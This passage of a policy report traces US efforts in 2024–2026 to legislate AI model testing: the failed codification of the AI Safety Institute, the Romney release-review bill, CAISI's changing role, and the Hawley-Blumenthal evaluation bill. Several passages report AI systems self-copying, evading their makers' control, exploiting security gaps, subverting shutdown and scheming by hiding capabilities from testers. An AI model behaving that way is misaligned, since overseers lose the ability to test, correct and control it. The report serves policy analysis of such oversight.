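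It is also uncertain whether a deal would have included the institute. Axios called the bills that the House Science Committee passed in September top contenders, but its example was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers computing power and data. Lobbyists at the law firm Greenberg Traurig thought the package "could" establish an AI safety institute, according to ID Tech Wire's *Lame Duck Session of Congress Could Prove Consequential for AI, Biometrics Sectors*. It is unclear which chamber's version the negotiators would have used.

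Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", in the defence bill or some other way. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had just become a co-sponsor of the Senate bill, argued that federal agencies could not all afford to hire their own AI experts and could share NIST's. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, said of the institute, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," but he expected Republicans to resist anything that cost money or resembled regulation.

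### Why the push failed

Republicans won the Senate in November and would soon control both chambers and the White House. Axios pointed out that they had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks. The talks had reportedly collapsed by the first week of December, according to *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*, a summary by the National Association of Counties.

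The defence bill's final text came out on 7 December without the package. It did establish an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency (Axios, 2024), so Congress was willing to write an AI body into law if it belonged to the military and intelligence agencies. Congress passed the bill on 18 December. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called its AI provisions the first and probably the only ones to pass in that Congress. Also on 18 December, the Congressional Budget Office sent the House Science Committee its cost estimate for H.R. 9497.

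Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said "chose to walk away" after the election. He was an interested party, but he thanked Young and Rounds by name and blamed a handful of their colleagues for the blockage. Axios (2024) similarly reported that a few Republican hold-outs had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Commerce Committee, was the only hold-out it named. He regarded the measures, including the Senate bill on the institute, as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach.

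Young replied that "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection" to the policy. His reply is too dismissive of Cruz, who had good reason not to want part of Biden's AI policy protected by law. But that reason does not explain what harm a voluntary institute would do, and Young was willing to edit the text to address specific concerns.

Cruz's opposition probably mattered a lot, but it is hard to know whether the bill would have passed without it. The other holdouts remain unnamed, and even Republicans who liked the institute could expect better terms in January.

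The House AI task force released its report later in December, too late to influence the defence bill. Obernolte had told NOTUS that getting AISI into law was one of his main priorities. MeriTalk later wrote that his plan to codify CAISI built on the task force's recommendations. That suggests the task force supported a statutory institute, but it does not show that the task force endorsed H.R. 9497 or the bill's rule on companies' data.

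The full House never voted on H.R. 9497, which expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Obernolte said a month later that he would try again (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). The House Science Committee unanimously approved his new bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026).

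## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act: a review office that could block release

On 19 December 2024, the day after Cantwell reported the Future of AI Innovation Act to the Senate, five other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616). It went much further than the earlier bill, as it would let a federal official forbid a company to release a model. Mitt Romney (R-Utah) was the lead sponsor, joined by Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) and Angus King (I-Maine).

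### The framework of April 2024

All of them except Hassan had set out the idea eight months earlier in a letter to Schumer and three other senators working on AI legislation. They warned that terrorists or hostile states could use advanced models to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the necessary information online, but they were more worried about a single tool that would gather it for people with no training.

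Under their framework, a developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. It would then need a licence to release the model. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might be licensed only for release to vetted customers.

The senators did not settle who would issue the licences. They listed four options and gave a short argument for each:

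- An interagency body could draw on specialists from across the government and keep their agencies coordinated. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks.
- The Commerce Department could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office responsible for the reporting rules under Biden's order.
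- The Energy Department had the national laboratories, expertise in supercomputing, and long experience with classified information.
- A new agency would suit risks that did not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities.

The argument for putting the office in the Department of Energy seems the strongest, at least on expertise. But the bill puts it in Commerce, and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, does not explain why. The most likely reason is that AISI and the export-control officials were already there.

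### The Office and its relation to AISI

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience would run it. The bill would authorize $50 million for the Office, five times what Congress gave AISI for fiscal 2024. The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay.

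The bill keeps part of the interagency option by requiring eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, to each lend the Office at least one employee for a year or more. The sponsors compared the Office's reviews to those of CFIUS, but CFIUS is a committee. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would make the decision and would also decide how much to involve other agencies in a review.

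AISI would have a small role. The bill would allow but not require NIST's director, acting through AISI, to offer best practices and technical assistance to the Office and to developers. It would not establish AISI in law or assign it any tests to run. If a president closed AISI, the Office could keep operating without it.

AISI could therefore stay the research body that Kelly had defended. But the bill does not bar AISI from passing what it learns in voluntary tests to an office that can block a release, so developers might volunteer less.

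### Which models and developers it covers

The bill covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. It drops the order's lower threshold for biology models, so a specialized biology model trained with 10^25 operations would not be reviewed, though it might be more dangerous than a general chatbot trained with ten times as many.

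A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this would exclude unreleased models, which the Office is supposed to review. A court would probably read the clause more sensibly, but the drafting is careless.

The term "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training a finished model further. A small company that adapted a very large open-source model could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated aim of not barring new entrants.

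### From buying chips to finishing training

The bill would require companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers, including who owns them and where they will use the product, and to report transactions that could threaten national security. Companies would not have to run these checks on American customers. Anyone who owns a data centre built to train covered models and capable of 10^20 operations per second would have to report its ownership and location.

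During training, developers would have to follow red-teaming standards that the Under Secretary writes. The standards could address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but they could extend to the choice of training data. A standard might require developers to filter out papers on making viruses more contagious.

Developers would also have to protect their model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would develop or choose the security standards. Developers would report to the Office on how they were applying both sets of rules.

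The bill omits the senators' April proposal to require notice before training. The Office might learn about a new model from a developer's reports, but no clause guarantees that it would do so before training began.

### The test before release

Before releasing a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the Under Secretary and submit the results. The sponsors called this a "take-home test". The test would measure whether the model increases the risk of an attack above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without a covered frontier model.

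The baseline is well chosen. If a student with a search engine and a smaller model can already find the recipe for a toxin, a frontier model that repeats it adds little risk. But a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous frontier model, because the student in the baseline has access to neither model.

Once the Under Secretary accepted the developer's notice, the Office could open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It would grade the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. It could also demand any other materials it considered necessary.

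The Under Secretary could prohibit release only after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer would have to be told of the prohibition within five days of the review's end and would be entitled to an explanation. It could then ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide. The bill does not mention appeals to a court, but a company denied release would very likely sue. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of rules restricting the release of models, examines the First Amendment and administrative law as possible grounds for such lawsuits.

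Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The Under Secretary could fine a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a full year, for breaking any other rule in the act.

The bill requires the test and the notice before release and bars the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but it does not require a developer to wait while the Office decides. A company could arguably submit its results one day and release the model the next. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps close this gap by regulation, since the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for the developers' duties. Otherwise, the gap would matter most for open-source models, because an order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

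### The four powers

S. 5616 comes close to granting the power to require a test. It would compel a developer to test its model with a government-designed evaluation, which is more than Biden's order required, but the company would run the test itself. Whether the Office could also insist on access to the model depends on how broadly one reads "additional materials".

A company could test its own models poorly without cheating. Finding out what a model can do takes skill and effort, and a team that wants to release next month may not try very hard to make its model misbehave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human existence, raised this problem in its comments on the April framework. MIRI (2024) argued that AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework" and asked for mandatory external audits, but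 the sponsors did not add them.

The Office would judge the finished model's safeguards and the developer's compliance with federal standards. It would not review safety frameworks, because the bill does not require developers to write them.

The Office therefore has substantial power to judge whether a company complies with the government's rules, but not whether it keeps its own promises. In the earlier example, the developer's managers cut two weeks of outside testing to four days. The Office could punish this only if its standards also required the two weeks. Even then, the violation would lead to a fine and would not by itself be grounds for prohibiting release.

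S. 5616 differs most from the year's two bills on the institute in letting the government stop a release. If the developer's test showed that its model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could forbid the release, regardless of the company's promises or objections.

The Under Secretary could not require developers to use the evaluation to test for anything beyond the five listed risks. MIRI had mainly asked for tests of whether a model might act on its own against its developer's wishes, for example by copying itself to another computer. It wanted these tests during training as well, because such a model could do harm before anyone released it. The Office could study new dangers and report on them to Congress every two years, but it could not block a model because of them.

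The bill would therefore catch misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, only if it showed up as one of the five risks, such as a cyberattack. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstates the bill's reach by presenting it as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment".

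MIRI also predicted that the compute threshold would become outdated. It estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would escape review. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them.

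### Is it a licence?

Requiring a licence for powerful AI models was once a respectable position. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how the government could approve models before release, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and RAND's Jason Matheny both supported licensing in Senate testimony. But after 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government came to worry more about overregulation.

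Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, made the standard objection in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week of Altman's testimony, long before S. 5616. The group argued that licences would slow innovation, burden smaller competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly described a later bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (quoted in Reason, 2025).

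The sponsors answered that their bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The phrase appears in their announcement but not in the bill, and neither explains it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* even listed the presumption among what developers would have to provide.

The text supports a modest version of the claim. The April framework would have required a developer to get the government's permission, whereas S. 5616 would let it release its model unless the Under Secretary prohibited the release. If the Under Secretary missed the five-day deadline for notifying the developer, that review could no longer justify a prohibition. S. 5616 also drops the framework's tiers and the word "licence".

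The difference might be small in practice, because the 90 days begin only when the Under Secretary accepts a developer's notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. Large companies would also hesitate to release a model during a review that might end in a prohibition. The objection about small competitors is weaker, since few could afford 10^26 operations, but it has some merit for those that fine-tune larger models.

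Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) claimed that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". But a three-month delay is significant in this industry. It may well be justified if it keeps a model that gives weapons advice off the market, and supporters would have done better to argue that than to play down the delay.

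### What became of it

AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists introduction as the only action on the bill. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee and expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The Center for AI Policy had recognized that it came too late to pass and hoped the next Congress would use it as a blueprint. Romney had called it a "starting point for discussion" with the incoming administration.

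Romney had not sought re-election and left the Senate that same day. His four co-sponsors stayed, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill in 2025 or 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a similar federal power to block unsafe models in September 2026.

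## The institute without a statute: from AISI to CAISI, 2025–2026

The three bills of 2024 expired on 3 January 2025. Donald Trump returned to the presidency 17 days later and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. AISI stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision, but it now had neither a presidential order nor a statute supporting it.

Over the next two years, without needing Congress's permission, the administration renamed the institute twice, removed one of its directors, restricted what it could publish and put other agencies in charge of a new testing programme.

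### The renaming of June 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay inside NIST and serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). The department criticized "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. AISI's standards were voluntary, so it is unclear how they had limited anyone.

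Commerce also gave the institute a new list of tasks. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the list at the time. NIST's current web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a very similar list. The table compares it with the work Commerce and AISI described in 2023 and 2024.

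| Subject | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Evaluate the most advanced models and support Commerce's work under Biden's order | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Models to test | Major new models from companies that sign agreements | American and foreign systems, including possible backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
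| Guidance | Voluntary practices for preventing deliberate misuse | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Risks | Safety in general, with guidance on misuse | National security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Joint work with UK AISI and similar institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and seek US dominance of international standards |

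MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. That was roughly right about testing, but the main additions to that mission concern foreign models and regulation.

Under the current list, the institute is also supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks". That makes sense for a model that can already write working attack code, but less so for the risk that a future model might act against its developer's wishes, which may be impossible to demonstrate until it happens.

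### Testing Chinese models

The administration gave CAISI more work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST, this included collaborating with leading American developers. The administration also instructed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted these instructions in a letter to Lutnick in August 2026.

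CAISI published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on 30 September 2025. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote that CAISI had found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's open-source models, and that publishing these findings helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

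An institute without compulsory powers can do this kind of work well. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, though it would need a developer's cooperation to evaluate an unreleased American model. American companies also had little reason to object to the results.

### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. According to a Washington Post story summarized by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic.

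Chris Fall took over about a week after that story and lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without explaining it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Khanna's letter treats Fall's departure as another White House ouster, which is possible, though Commerce called it a resignation.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. The department told CyberScoop that he would "continue to oversee" it, so in practice there was no longer a layer of management between CAISI and the head of NIST. The institute still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that also mentions other departures.

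### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House published a legislative framework for AI in March 2026. It consisted of recommendations to Congress, so it gave CAISI no new duties or powers. The administration's next major step was an executive order on frontier models, which did not require action by Congress.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

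Mitchell describes the earlier draft as broader than the signed order, whereas Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), calls the two nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

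The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the testing programme. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the capability threshold is secret, so developers cannot know in advance exactly where it is.

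The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure

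Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days, or none, without breaking any rule. The period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release.

By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore grants none of the four powers over companies. The government cannot use it to require a test or delay a release, and it does not mention safety frameworks.

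The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, when they build the programme. The NSA's director must consult CISA and two White House officials about which models are covered, but does not have to consult Commerce. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would be sensible, but the order does not require it.

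There are decent reasons to put the NSA in charge, since it has more experience of cyber operations than a standards agency, and a public test of attack skills can reveal too much about how to attack. These reasons are weaker for dangers other than cyberattacks. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon still depends on CAISI's agreements with the companies.

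The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Transformer had reported earlier that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the new standards, but without the text, outsiders could not check whether the framework gave it that role.

### The halt to publication

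Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing that month's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the center was continuing its frontier model tests and research as before.

A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials responsible and says the halt would last until the government had implemented the June order. It also says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's figure counts completed evaluations, and CAISI may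 have published far fewer.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June to object. He supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers build better tests. Budd is a Republican, so his letter suggests that CAISI's work had support beyond the party that created it.

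The halt had exceptions. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's web page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. Both exceptions concern Chinese models, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones.

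Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models became narrower. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. The Action Plan had called for publishing such findings, but only "as appropriate", which left officials free to publish nothing, and no statute required them to publish.

Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to press developers to follow voluntary guidance, as Kelly hoped they would. A bank, for example, cannot ask Microsoft about a weakness that CAISI found in a model if CAISI has told only Microsoft and the White House.

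CAISI continued to publish guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The practices cover incidents in which an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks its operator's controls. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, these incidents originate in the AI system itself. According to the guidance, companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit gaps in their security.

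This is close to the danger that MIRI wanted the Romney bill to cover. The practices are sensible. One is to start or resume a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. But this leaves the decision to the leaders, and no agency can overrule them.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The most consequential federal decision about AI models in this period was to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and this took the models offline. So the government could already stop a release, at least in some circumstances, under a law that Congress had passed for another purpose. The June order's clause against licensing does not remove that power, because the order preserves any authority that a law gives to an agency.

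CAISI and the officials who imposed the controls belonged to the same department. Even so, Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, seems to have had less influence.

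According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who discussed the first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. One was Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

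Outsiders cannot easily judge whether CAISI's test results supported the controls, because the administration had restricted what CAISI could publish. Reporting on who argued for what suggests that officials would have made much the same decision without the results, though the results might have fully justified it.

CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. The administration says it opposes licensing, but in these cases it decided whether and when companies could offer particular models, without a published standard. A developer would have learned more about how to get its next model approved from the president's advisers than from CAISI's tests.

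### Money and staff

Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million in funding for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. ABC News reports only the $10 million appropriation, the same amount as for fiscal 2024.

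Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News says CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two figures are consistent if Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, up from the figure of about $65 million that Kelly's interviewer mentioned in 2024. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, though most of the leading developers are American.

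The difference shows in the results companies report. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but CAISI may have given companies findings that they did not publish. CAISI's staff are well regarded, and Paul Christiano still leads its safety work. A small team can run excellent tests, but it can't run many in the few weeks before a release.

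### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

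CAISI would be an obvious choice to check whether the companies keep these promises, since it already has agreements with several of them. But ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. CAISI could not do the job properly on its own initiative, because a company could decline to hand over its internal records.

On 29 September Trump also signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law permits, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434. CAISI soon took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI. A statute would not necessarily have prevented the change, since the NSA's AI Security Center, which Congress wrote into law in December 2024,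 appears to have become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

A more important change followed on 4 October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In his announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump presented the Force as following from the accord. It answers to Trump and Wiles. Its other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none from Commerce, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

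One of the Force's jobs is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. This overlaps with CAISI's intended role as the industry's main contact for testing, and companies will probably pay more attention to the Force because it answers to the president. The Force also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to Cybernews, the Force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents under existing authorities, which would not include any new power for CAISI.

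On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to co-manage the institute. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

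Former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen, since officials left out of the decision on Mythos would be more likely to be heard if they were inside the White House, but would find it harder to tell the public something the president did not want to hear.

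The Associated Press story also calls the institute "an independent division" of Commerce. This is doubtful, because the institute's web page is still on NIST's site and, according to the same story, its acting director also heads its "parent institute." By the start of December 2026, the institute seems to have been formally part of NIST but in practice partly under the White House.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections. They had promised oversight of AI companies, but their plans for AI policy were still unclear on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

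### Survival and influence

The institute arguably did fine without a law. Its founding order was revoked within 15 months and many Republicans disliked its name, but the Trump administration kept the institute, gave it work in the Action Plan and let it sign agreements with more companies. It still has technical staff whom other agencies would struggle to replace.

CAISI also clearly lost influence. It ran tests, but the people deciding about Mythos and GPT-5.6 relied mostly on other advice. The June order then gave the NSA the main role in judging which models are dangerous enough to matter.

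It is less clear that the missing statute caused this. Neither of the 2024 bills to codify the institute would have protected Burns. The Senate committee's version did not provide for a director, and the House bill let the head of NIST choose one. Neither bill required the institute to publish its test results or export-control officials to consider them. The House bill authorized $10 million for a single year, the amount Congress gave the institute without it.

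UK AISI is also evidence against giving legal powers too much weight. Transformer notes that the British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it seems to have more influence across its government and works closely with the country's cyber security agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Money and a government that wants the institute's advice probably explain more of the difference than law does.

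A statute would have helped most with the reporting lines. If it had said that the institute's staff answer to the head of NIST, they could have cited it when the White House asked them to report to it instead. Protecting CAISI from the rest of what happened would have taken a more demanding law than either 2024 bill. That law would have needed a director whom the president could not easily remove, a duty to publish results that are safe to publish, and a requirement that Commerce consider CAISI's tests before blocking a model.

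## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: mandatory testing at the Energy Department

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, rather than at the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. It would fine developers who refused at least $1 million a day.

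The bill went against the administration's policy. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with Trump's AI Action Plan, released two months earlier, which put innovation ahead of safeguards. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley complained that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also backed the 2024 bills, welcomed this one.

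### Which models and developers it covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has five short sections. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Unlike the Romney bill (S. 5616), it applies regardless of a model's purpose, so a weather-forecasting model above that threshold would need testing, just as a chatbot would.

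The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, perhaps one based on what a model can do. It would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which the president would normally have to sign. Congress can already change the threshold that way without a proposal from the Secretary, so the clause adds very little.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. It has no exemption for small companies or universities, and it does not say how much modification is substantial. The definition also includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the sponsors evidently wanted the programme to cover developers before they finished a model. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a system counts as advanced only if it "was trained" with the threshold amount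 of computing power.

Deploying a model means providing access to it outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release. A company that used a model only internally would not be deploying it, but might still have to take part in the testing program, because that duty does not depend on deployment.

### What the tests would look for

The Secretary would have 90 days to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its main task would be to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines as an incident involving:

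- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will use the AI as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behaviour
- an attempt at any of the above

The bill describes seven kinds of loss of control. Some are what safety researchers worry about most, such as a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others cover almost any malfunction. A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 "behaves contrary to its instruction", so on a literal reading, everyday errors by every model on the market would count as loss of control. The testers would have to decide which failures matter, and the bill includes no severity scale.

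The bill defines scheming behaviour more clearly, as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. Testers have a particular reason to look for this, since a model that recognized a test and deliberately did badly could look harmless. Romney and his colleagues left out such tests despite MIRI's request, but Hawley and Blumenthal put them near the centre of their programme.

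The clause on weapons is oddly narrow because it refers to an "adversary of the United States Government". That term may not cover an untrained person with no political aims who used a model to make a biological weapon at home. The department could probably test for this risk anyway, because its report to Congress would have to cover "weaponization potential" in general.

A model's effect on labour markets is harder to test in a laboratory. A red team can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working attack code, but the effect on jobs depends on the model's price, who buys it and how they use it, so economists would have to study it after release.

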